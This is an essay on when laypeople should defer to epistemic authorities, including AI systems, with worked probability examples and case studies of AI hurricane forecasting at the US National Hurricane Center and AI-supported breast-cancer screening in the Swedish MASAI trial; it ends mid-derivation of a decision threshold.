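Lackey argues that people can often do better than strict deference by following the authority except when they know or are certain that it is wrong, or find its answer highly doubtful. Hexsel replies in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* that laypeople can seldom know when an authority is wrong, and that certainty is a bad substitute for knowledge because people are often certain about a subject because they know so little about it. S. E. Bokros adds that anyone who could reliably spot the authority's mistakes on some set of questions would be the better judge of those questions, so the authority would not be an authority for that person on them.

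These replies show that feeling certain is not enough to justify overriding an authority. A particular person may still be able to identify cases in which their own judgement is better than the authority's, and a record of each override and its outcome can settle whether they can. Hurricane forecasters have kept similar records for years, which the next section examines.

### Mattering without changing the verdict

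Lackey has a better objection, that the track record supports following the authority but not setting one's own reasons aside. A person could keep weighing her own reasons, give the authority's judgement so much weight that it always wins, and get just as many answers right.

She would also know more about how much to trust each one. In the example, the authority's 90% reliability amounts to odds of 9 to 1, and your 70% to odds of 7 to 3. Because the errors are independent, you can multiply the odds when you agree, which gives 21 to 1, or about 95% confidence in the shared answer. When you disagree, you divide them, which gives 27 to 7, or about 79% confidence in the authority's answer. The authority's answer is more likely to be right in both cases. Your view would change which answer to accept only on a question where you were more than 90% reliable.

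But the authority is more than four times as likely to be wrong when you disagree with it as when you agree. If a second test is worth its cost whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, it is worth ordering one after every disagreement but never after an agreement. Someone who discarded her own view before seeing the authority's answer would put the chance of error at 10% every time, so she couldn't tell which cases needed a second test.

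Arnon Keren, who defends a form of preemption himself, has pointed out that a layperson can make fewer errors than the expert by suspending judgement in some of the cases where they disagree. If you withhold an answer in all 34 disagreements, you avoid 7 of the expert's 10 errors but give up 27 right answers. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 3.9 times as bad as a right one is good.

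Bokros argues that suspending judgement does not improve accuracy if it means being 50% confident. Bokros uses the Brier score, a standard measure that penalises a belief by the squared distance between one's confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). In the disagreements, 50% confidence always receives a penalty of 0.25, while 79% confidence receives about 0.16 on average. Keren's policy therefore suits people who must either commit to an answer or stay silent, such as witnesses or encyclopaedia editors, but people who can hold a belief tentatively don't need it.

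All these figures depend on your errors being independent of the authority's. If the authority has already taken into account everything that led you to your view, and has judged it better than you could, your agreement may add no new evidence, and your confidence should stay at 90%. But agreement can still be informative when you both have the same evidence. Two people adding up the same bill can make different mistakes, so matching totals are a good sign that neither made one.

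### Evidence that one's own reasons are no use

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann instead base preemption on undercutting defeat. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. Their appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid the red is and however many times he looks again. On this account, an expert's verdict undercuts a layperson's reasons in a similar way, because it is evidence that somebody more skilled has already assessed those reasons, together with many others the layperson lacks.

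Hexsel states the argument in terms of credence, a person's degree of confidence that something is true. If a layperson learns an expert's credence but still gives her own evidence any weight, her credence will differ at least slightly from the expert's. Yet she has good reason to think that the expert's credence fits the evidence better than hers does. Moving from the expert's credence to one she should regard as less accurate is irrational, so she should give her own evidence no weight. This argument also gives Hexsel an answer to Lackey. If the authority's word has enough weight, it will always determine *which* answer the layperson believes, but any weight she gives her own evidence will still affect how confident she is.

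Grundmann attaches three conditions to replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgement. The layperson must have no reason to believe that she holds evidence from the field that the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational answer. A patient who remembers a bad reaction to a drug, and has never told the doctor, fails the first condition and may rely on the memory. A schoolgirl who learns from her teacher that Einstein denied absolute simultaneity meets all three. Einstein shared her everyday impression that two events either happen together or don't, so it isn't evidence that he lacked.

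An expert's judgement replaces only those of a layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field, which Grundmann defines by its methods. An astronomer, for example, is much better than a layperson at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing that it is there once it is visible in the night sky.

Constantin and Grundmann can allow the calculation in which disagreement lowered confidence from 90% to 79%, although the argument seems to forbid it. They distinguish using a piece of evidence from using the fact that one has reacted to it in a certain way. Someone whose total differs from the accountant's may not use the sum itself to argue against the accountant's answer, but she may treat the fact that a fairly careful person got a different total as a reading from a second, less accurate instrument. Preemption then permits most of the adjustment that the odds require,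 but it forbids returning to the sum and giving one's own working more weight because it looks so convincing.

Grundmann (2026) develops the position at book length in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*. He now explains preemption through higher-order defeat, which is evidence about how well one has reasoned rather than about the question itself. He answers ten common challenges and maintains that laypeople can still scrutinise experts rationally. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, he objects to the principle that people should use their own critical thinking without restriction.

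### When the verdict looks absurd

Zagzebski imagines a trusted physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She says that the patient may reject the advice, because he has more trust in his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills than in his judgement that the physician is a good guide to his health. He stops regarding the physician as an authority. Jäger agrees that authority can lapse in this way, and partly for this reason defines it relative to a time.

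Lackey doubts that a defender of preemption can give this answer. To notice that the advice is crazy, the patient has to compare it with what he knows about pills, but the physician's word was supposed to replace that knowledge. She also thinks many people would never notice. In her example, a pastor teaches that women are morally inferior to men, and the churchgoers have learned from one another to find this reasonable. On Zagzebski's theory, it is rational for them to believe him as long as they regard him as an authority.

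Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. A reason with no weight can't overturn whatever removed its weight, just as Fred can't refute his colleague by looking at the widgets again. How, then, could anyone notice the absurdity? Grundmann's answer is that screened-off reasons are still in the patient's head and can make a claim *seem* false, even when he may not use them to judge it.

A layperson needs reasons from outside the field to reject an expert's claim. He may know that other experts disagree, see that the claim contradicts itself, or find that it conflicts with another discipline. A patient told to take thousands of pills an hour can doubt the instruction because he would normally have heard of doctors prescribing such doses. If a television forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, viewers can reject the forecast using what they know about physics. If five friends share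 a €242 bill and one calculates that each owes €450, the others can reject the figure because a part can't be larger than the whole.

Grundmann finds that reasons of this kind are enough in six of the eight such cases he considers. The other two are versions of the pills and the pastor in which the listener lives in an isolated community and can't find out what other experts think. He accepts that believing the claim could be rational there. He adds that with so much at stake, the patient might need a second physician's opinion before believing or acting on the claim, but thinks the same would be true of advice that sounded normal.

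He accepts this consequence because a claim's seeming absurd is weak evidence that it is false. Adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would leave a gap of 1.9 metres between the rope and the ground all the way round, but most people would guess that the gap would be close to zero. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Expert findings are especially likely to seem absurd to laypeople because they often conflict with what laypeople already believe.

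These examples count against rejecting whatever sounds absurd, but Lackey needs only the weaker claim that absurdity deserves some weight. Bokros shows how a theory of deference might give it that weight. Under the proposed rule, a person must either defer to someone or stop regarding her as better placed on the question. He should keep his own view if he was surer of it beforehand than he was that she was better placed, and defer if he was less sure. Suppose the patient was 99% sure that the physician knew better than he did on any medical question, and 99.9999% sure that he shouldn't take 4,000 pills an hour. By his own estimate, he is 10,000 times as likely to have misjudged the physician as to need the pills.

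Under this rule, the patient's medical beliefs help decide whom he believes, but they may not directly determine his conclusion. Bokros concedes that the patient's final view then rests indirectly on all his evidence. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* identifies the same tension between using evidence to choose authorities and believing them on their authority.

An expert may also lie. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey raises this problem against both Zagzebski's version of the theory and Constantin and Grundmann's. One of her examples, according to Hexsel, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical expertise to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When a patient objects, such a doctor assures her that the procedure is standard. Whether a procedure is standard is a medical question, so preemption seems to require her to set her doubts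 aside.

Hexsel replies that, under the theory, people should adopt what an expert believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is saying. That is true, but it does little to help a patient who can't tell what he believes. Hexsel also argues that if the assault has already begun, the patient has strong reason to distrust the doctor's word before the question of deferring to it arises. This reply is better, but it depends on her recognising the assault, which the doctor's assurance is meant to prevent. A chaperone or a second doctor would protect her more reliably than either theory of belief. A good record of accuracy can't justify deference to someone who may have a motive to deceive.

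### Reasons worth keeping when the expert is right

The argument so far has been about getting answers right, but some critics think preemption is a mistake even when the authority is always right.

Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) focuses on cases of agreement. Suppose a student proves a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it on the basis of the same proof. Under Zagzebski's thesis, she should now replace the proof with the fact that her professor believes the theorem, which seems to leave her worse off. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see how their own considerations fit among the reasons for and against a view, and so understand the subject better.

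Katherine Dormandy objects to replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgement. She argues that someone who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't base it on them is missing part of what would justify it. On her "proper basing" view, a belief should rest on all the reasons that support it, including the authority's word. Lackey worries that a person who has set aside everything but an authority's word for years has had no need to gather evidence or listen to the other side, so she has nothing else to rely on if the authority turns out to be a fraud.

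Grundmann replies that understanding is a further goal, which can come later. The layperson first believes the expert, and then practises the reasoning without relying on it. Once she regularly reaches the expert's answers this way, she has become an expert herself and may trust her own reasoning. Until then, she is safer relying on the expert even when they agree, because she may have reached the right answer by luck. This advice is sensible for a beginner but less convincing for the student with the proof, whose grounds are as good as the professor's.

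It also assumes that the expert can supply the reasoning to practise. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague only had time to tell her that a patient's scans show pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to the patient. The diagnosis is correct and she has good reason to believe it, but Lackey thinks she should not have asserted it outright as his doctor, because she can't answer any questions about it. A clinician who relays an AI system's output without knowing what lies behind it is in much the same position.

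Lackey concludes that people should treat experts as advisers, much as a jury treats expert witnesses, and judge them partly by how well they explain and listen. She sees an advantage in this because laypeople can assess these skills even when they can't tell which expert is right. Judging chatbots this way could mislead people, since chatbots explain wrong answers as clearly and patiently as right ones.

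### Being unsure who knows better

Bokros's formal model, which Lange cites in support of the total evidence view, treats accuracy as the only goal and asks which rule for changing one's mind best serves it. The simplest is complete deference:

S\*(p) = A(p).

Here A(p) is the authority's credence in a claim p, and S\*(p) is the credence the person should have after learning A(p). The formula doesn't include the person's earlier credence, so it expresses preemption mathematically. If the authority's credence has the higher expected accuracy, and the person knows nothing that the authority doesn't, no other rule does better.

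The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a different rule for someone who does know something extra, which he called treating the other person as a guru:

S\*(p) = A(p | e′).

Under Elga's rule, a person should believe what the authority would believe if she also had the person's extra evidence. Bokros imagines an amateur detective who finds a clue pointing to one suspect after the chief inspector has said she is confident that another is guilty. Elga's rule is better than complete deference here, but it is hard to apply because the amateur hasn't read the police file, and the clue might fit the inspector's theory in the eyes of someone who has. He would do best to give the inspector the clue and then defer to her conclusion.

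Suppose a medical system puts the chance that the man with asthma is in danger at 10%. Suppose also that his ten previous attacks all stopped when he used the inhaler, and that this history doubles the odds of danger now. If he left the history out of his message, he should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%. If he included it, the 10% already reflects it, and doubling the odds would count the same evidence twice. With a chatbot, he can easily add the missing fact and ask again. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a relative's dismissive remark could also shift ChatGPT Health's advice, so the new answer won't always be better.

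Bokros's last rule is for a person who isn't sure that the other party is better placed:

S\*(p) = w × A(p) + (1 − w) × S(p).

S(p) is the person's earlier credence, and w is how confident she is that the other party knows better. If the supposed authority is 90% confident and she was 30% confident, she should end up at 90% when w is 1, at 87% when w is 0.95, and at 72% when w is 0.7. Her earlier view has no effect only when she is completely certain that the other party knows better, and hardly anyone should be that certain. Bokros therefore sides with the total evidence view, but accepts that in most dealings with real experts w is so close to 1 that the layperson's earlier opinion makes almost no difference.

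Bokros's rule averages the two confidence levels, so the result can't be higher than the larger one. If you are 70% confident and the authority is 90% confident, it gives something between the two, whereas multiplying the odds gives 95%. Bokros's rule is for a person who has no information that the other party lacks, and multiplying the odds is for two judges whose errors are independent. A person who doesn't know which situation she is in can't tell whether agreement should make her more confident.

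### Deferring to AI by default

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the preemption view applied to AI systems that qualify as authorities. He sees its appeal, since a specialised system may be more accurate than any person and doesn't get tired. But he rejects it, because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine.

Authorities don't know everything. When a system has an impressive record and hidden workings, its users are more likely to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. This danger is real, but it comes from a factual mistake that Constantin and Grundmann's first condition is meant to guard against. The man with asthma has good reason to believe that a chatbot lacks evidence he never gave it.

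Another problem is entrenchment, which Lackey's churchgoers also face. Algorithms can shape what people see without people noticing, and Lange argues that AI systems lack the signs of trouble that human authorities show, such as hesitation or incoherence. The first point is hard to answer, but the second fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can hedge, contradict itself or give a different answer when someone asks again.

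His remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own reasons and gives them nothing in return. A doctor who abandons her reasoning for an AI's unexplained output has a conclusion but doesn't understand the reasons for it. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but they may not describe how it reached its answer.

Lange proposes a version of the total evidence view in place of preemptionism. On his account, the user should withhold or revisit deference under the four conditions described in the first section, and otherwise defers. This default raises the question of how his account differs from the defeasible preemption that Constantin and Grundmann defend.

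| Situation | Lange | Constantin and Grundmann |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's proven field | Withhold or revisit deference | No authority on this question, so the user's own reasons count |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | Withhold or revisit deference | Less reason to regard the system as an expert |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | Withhold or revisit deference | Suspend judgement |
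| The user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider | Withhold or revisit deference | Those reasons keep their weight |
| None of these | Defer | Defer |

The two accounts lead to nearly the same advice in every row. None of Lange's four conditions allows a user to reject an answer just because it looks wrong given evidence the system already had, so the advice matches even for absurd answers, where one might expect Lange to side with Lackey.

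Lange claims that his account protects human skills because experts must stay alert for reasons to withhold deference. But people who follow Constantin and Grundmann's account must watch for the same reasons, and they need just as much knowledge of the field to notice that a system has overlooked something. The risk of losing skills is a reason to keep people practising, whichever account is right.

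A difference remains in the last row if "defer" there means leaning heavily on the output rather than simply adopting it. Suppose, for example, that an archivist is trying to read a faded date in a scanned parish register. A handwriting-recognition system that is right 90% of the time reads it as 1841. To her it looks like 1847, and she is right 70% of the time on such entries. She has seen only the scan, the system is working within its field, and she is not a comparably reliable authority, so none of the four conditions applies.

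If she adopts the system's reading and sets her own aside, she should put the chance that it is wrong at 10%. If she weighs the two readings, and their errors are independent, the chance is 21%. Either way, she should believe that the date is 1841. But if a trip to see the original register is worth making whenever the chance of error exceeds 15%, she should go if she weighs the readings and stay at home if she simply adopts the system's. Constantin and Grundmann's view could also justify the trip, provided she treats her own reading as a second instrument and doesn't go back to arguing about the shape of the last digit.

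The default in the last row may seldom apply to AI advice. Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability and some way for users to detect errors. The archivist also needs to know how often she is right herself, and whether she and the system tend to misread the same entries. Few people have such figures about their own judgement, but hurricane forecasters do, because they can score both their own forecasts and the AI's against each storm's actual path.

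## Hurricane forecasts: do experts improve on the AI they consult?

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicts the path and strength of tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Its forecasters began consulting AI weather models during the 2025 season, and Google DeepMind's model is now often more accurate than they are. NHC scores its own forecasts and the models' against what each storm did, so anyone can check whether the experts do better by weighing the AI's forecast or by adopting it. In 2025, and in 2026 up to early September, the forecasters would mostly have predicted storms' paths more accurately by adopting the DeepMind model's forecast. Adopting its strength forecasts would have improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it considerably.

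### From many models to one forecast

Every six hours while a storm is active, an NHC forecaster predicts where its centre will be and how strong its winds will be, at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the models that forecasters consult. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and statistical models rely on how past storms behaved. Consensus aids combine several models into one forecast. One of the best, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and is designed to correct that model's known biases.

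Google DeepMind's model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to *WeatherNext* (2026). It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so it can generate many scenarios for each storm (50 at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026). If the scenarios differ widely, forecasters have a reason to trust their average less. DeepMind's August 2026 paper in *Nature* found that the model's three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That test compared it with other models on storms from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show whether forecasters can improve on the model's forecasts.

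In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the National Hurricane Center's operations chief, explains that a model's forecast can swing wildly from one run to the next, so specialists judge which models best capture a given storm and blend those. They also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm doesn't do. If so, forecasters sometimes have evidence that could justify departing from the AI's forecast.

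### What the scores show

The table gives the average errors for 2025, from Cangialosi and colleagues. Each comparison covers the same set of forecasts for all three.

| Average error, 2025 | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic path (nautical miles)** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
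| HCCA consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| **Eastern Pacific path (nautical miles)** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| HCCA consensus | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| **Atlantic strength (knots)** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
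| HCCA consensus | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| **Eastern Pacific strength (knots)** | | | | | |
| Official forecast | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| HCCA consensus | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |

One to three days ahead, the DeepMind model's errors on the paths of Atlantic storms were 15% to 18% smaller than those in the official forecasts, a lead that Cangialosi and colleagues call slight. In the eastern Pacific, the model was 27% better at four days. At these ranges, forecasters would have made smaller errors by copying the model than they did by weighing its output against other information, as Raz's track-record argument predicts.

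The forecasters and the AI predicted the strength of Atlantic storms about equally well, so the forecasters lost little or no accuracy by weighing the AI's forecast instead of copying it. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters were more accurate at every lead time, and copying the AI would have increased their average error by 8% to 27%.

Forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that forecasters detected more of these episodes in the Atlantic than any model did. One of the storms was Hurricane Melissa. NHC predicted that it would reach Category 5, the highest, when it was still in Category 1, and gave Jamaica almost three days' notice. NHC's forecasts of Melissa's strength were more accurate than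 every model's at nearly every lead time, although the forecasters said that DeepMind's model had given them the confidence to make those forecasts.

The 2026 scores are similar. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reports that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model beat the official forecast of storms' paths by as much as 30% five days ahead. The two predicted storms' strength equally well, and HCCA predicted it best.

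These results are hard to reconcile with Hogsett's claim, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. The claim was fair for the older models, since over 2023–25 the official forecasts of Atlantic storm paths were about 5% more skilful than the best single model with a three-year record. It was not true of DeepMind's model in 2025.

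### When averaging beats the best adviser

Blending the forecasts of several models worked well for years because different models make different mistakes. If one model puts the storm too far east and another puts it too far west, the errors partly cancel, so the average can be closer to the storm's actual position than either forecast.

Suppose two models' east–west errors are zero on average, with typical sizes a and b (strictly, standard deviations). Let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The typical error of a simple average is

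½ √(a² + b² + 2rab).

If one model's forecasts are typically off by 60 miles and another's by 80, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by 50 miles, less than the better model's error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.46, the average is off by 60 miles, the same as the better model. If they are perfectly correlated, the average is off by 70 miles, and a forecaster would do better to ignore the worse model.

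Averaging can also fail when one adviser is far better than the other. If the typical errors are 60 and 120 miles, a simple average is typically off by 67 miles even when the errors are unrelated. Giving the better model 80% of the weight reduces this to 54, so the worse model is still useful. Its best weight shrinks as the correlation between the errors rises, and reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the two errors (here 0.5). At that correlation, someone whose own judgement has twice the AI's typical error should defer to it completely, even on the total evidence view.

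This largely explains the 2025 scores. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, DeepMind's average path error was 66.5 miles, and the next-best single model's was 100.4. HCCA, which did not then include DeepMind's model, had an error of 87.4. The official forecast's error was 81.4, about what one would expect if forecasters gave the AI some weight but too little. At five days, DeepMind's model and three others were within about 7 miles of each other, and HCCA beat them all. The best single models also had similar errors on the strength of eastern Pacific storms, and there both HCCA and the forecasters usually beat DeepMind's model.

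Forecasts of Atlantic storm strength fit this pattern less well, since HCCA did worse than three of the single models when forecasting three days ahead. Rapid intensification was unusually common that year, and if most models missed the same episodes, averaging their forecasts would not have helped.

### Other reasons the forecasters might have lost

The forecasters' caution about DeepMind's model was reasonable in 2025, though it looks worse in hindsight. They were using the model for the first time, and when a dozen models are compared, one may rank first partly by luck. Their caution became harder to defend once the model ranked first again in 2026.

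A model that finishes after the official forecast could also have an unfair advantage, because it uses fresher data. The American global model's noon run finishes about an hour after NHC has released the forecast for that cycle, so forecasters use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. NHC's comparison scores only "early" models, which are available in time or adjusted in this way, so fresher data can't explain DeepMind's lead. But Cangialosi and colleagues also report that some AI models did not consistently arrive in time for routine use. If DeepMind's was among them, part of its lead comes from forecasters sometimes not having its output, rather than from how they weighed it.

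A more important complication is that NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. If the models suddenly shift a storm's predicted track 60 miles east, a forecaster might move the official track 30 miles and wait six hours to see whether the shift lasts. Lowry describes how DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, jumped around before settling on an eastward trend, while the official track moved east gradually. DeepMind's average error was much lower, but James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had found the right track faster. To measure how much accuracy is lost to this steadiness, NHC could smooth DeepMind's forecasts until they are as steady as its own, then score them.

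The number of storms is also small. The five-day scores for 2025 rest on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of those are successive forecasts of the same storm, so the official forecasts' lead of 4.6 miles at five days in the Atlantic means very little. The early 2026 scores include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's only one, Isaias, came in October (WFTV, *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*, 2026). DeepMind's lead on storms' paths is still convincing because it appeared in two oceans in 2025 and again in 2026.

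### Two advisers with the same blind spot

By the time Isaias formed, NHC was relying on DeepMind's model much more heavily. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that forecasters closely matched the model's prediction from the start, while many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track. Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle, as DeepMind's model had predicted, rather than further west. But according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), NHC's blended forecast was better than DeepMind's on the storm's strength.

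A second AI model would not necessarily have made that bet safer. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that scientists usually train AI models of hurricane strength on the same two kinds of data, observations and simulations. Observations are sparse over the open ocean, and simulations inherit the approximations of the physics models that produced them. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms are. Correcting that bias would help, but averaging models that share it can't remove it. If one model is 20 knots too low and another is 30 knots too low, their average is 25 knots too low.

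The same problem affects anyone who asks two chatbots. Suppose each answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they agree, the shared answer is right about 99% of the time. If the second is also wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, a shared answer is right about 94% of the time. If they make all the same mistakes, it is right 90% of the time, so asking the second doesn't help. The man with asthma will probably learn more from a peak-flow meter than from a second chatbot trained on much the same text.

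A consensus forecast can also include a model that the forecaster consults separately. In 2026 NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids. If a forecaster weights DeepMind's model and a consensus equally, and that model makes up one-fifth of the consensus, its total weight is 60%. When the two agree, it is partly because both include DeepMind's forecast.

If a whole profession starts from one model, a colleague's second opinion loses much of its value as a check. That loss matters more because forecasters often don't know why Google DeepMind's model gets a forecast right, which makes it harder to tell when it is about to fail. The company says that how the model predicts so accurately from such coarse data is still an open research question. An agency that dropped its physics models because DeepMind's is usually more accurate would lose the guidance whose errors are most likely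 to differ from its own, so physics models can be worth keeping even if they are less accurate every season.

### A path is not an evacuation order

Even if NHC adopted DeepMind's tracks unchanged, local officials would still have to decide whom to evacuate. NHC draws its forecast cone from circles that contain two-thirds of its past errors, and for the Atlantic in 2026 the three-day circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles. Officials must therefore consider places far from the forecast track. A hospital and a hotel on the same beach could reasonably make different choices on the same forecast, because moving intensive-care patients can kill them and takes longer than moving hotel guests.

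The preference for steady forecasts makes more sense here, because an official who has sent buses to one county can't easily recall them six hours later when a model changes its output. A slightly less accurate forecast can lead to better decisions if people can plan around it, and average track error doesn't measure that benefit. So the scores support deferring to DeepMind about where a storm is going, but they don't settle what NHC should tell the public or what a mayor should do.

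### Why forecasters can find out

Forecasters repeat the same task every six hours and know within five days how far off they were. The storm takes the same path whatever they predict, so acting on a forecast doesn't hide whether it was right. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page publishes the error of each official Atlantic forecast back to 1970, so outsiders can check the comparison too.

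Forecasters could do better than the AI on some storms, perhaps those that intensify rapidly, even if season averages don't show it. A log of when they overrule DeepMind's model would show whether they can identify such storms in advance.

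## Breast-cancer screening: how reliability and stakes set the limit of deference

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of healthy women every year or two to find cancers before they cause symptoms. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each X-ray, called a mammogram, and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. If they clear a woman by mistake, the cancer may go undetected for two years, whereas a hurricane forecaster learns within five days how wrong a forecast was. Because cancers are also rare, at fewer than one in every hundred women screened, only a very large trial can show whether radiologists should rely on an AI system that reads mammograms.

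The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), with nearly 106,000 women, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast-cancer screening. Screening with AI found more cancers and needed far fewer readings by radiologists. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial tested AI and radiologists working together and didn't show how well the AI would do alone. Its results bear on how likely it must be that a recommendation is right before someone acts on it, and on when it is worth paying a person to check it.

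### How the trial divided the work

Women came to four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022, and software randomly assigned each scan to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each scan that scored 10.

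*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, radiologists found the following numbers of cancers at each score.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
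| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists were over 350 times as likely to find cancer in a woman who scored 10 as in one who scored 7 or less. The score therefore gave them a good indication of how likely cancer was in a case like the one they were reading, which an overall accuracy figure does not.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologists had instructions to look for themselves before turning the marks on. They also had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of those women. So they let the AI decide how many people should read each scan but kept the decision about whom to recall.

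### More cancers with fewer readings

Two papers report the results for the whole trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted cancers, false alarms and readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the women for two years to see which cancers screening had missed.

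| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

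Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear scan and before the next screening. These were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by that standard, but it did not establish that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers.

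The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up over the next two years. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain some of the gap, but most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years without AI. Some would have become dangerous, and others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

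Encouragingly, Hernström and colleagues report that the extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers (ones that have not invaded the surrounding tissue), which are the most likely to be harmless. If the AI is helping radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at their next screening.

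The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the extra cancers were found because of the scores, the marks or the way radiologists divided their time. It also had no group in which AI read scans alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested this. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as no worse. Radiologists therefore can't justify keeping the final decision just by saying that they find more cancers than AI would.

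### How sure is sure enough to act?

Suppose an AI recommends recalling a woman, and p is the probability that the recommendation is right. Let C be the loss from acting wrongly (here, a needless recall) and B the loss from failing to act when one should (a missed cancer). Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and not acting has an expected loss of p × B. Acting is better whenever

p > C / (C + B).

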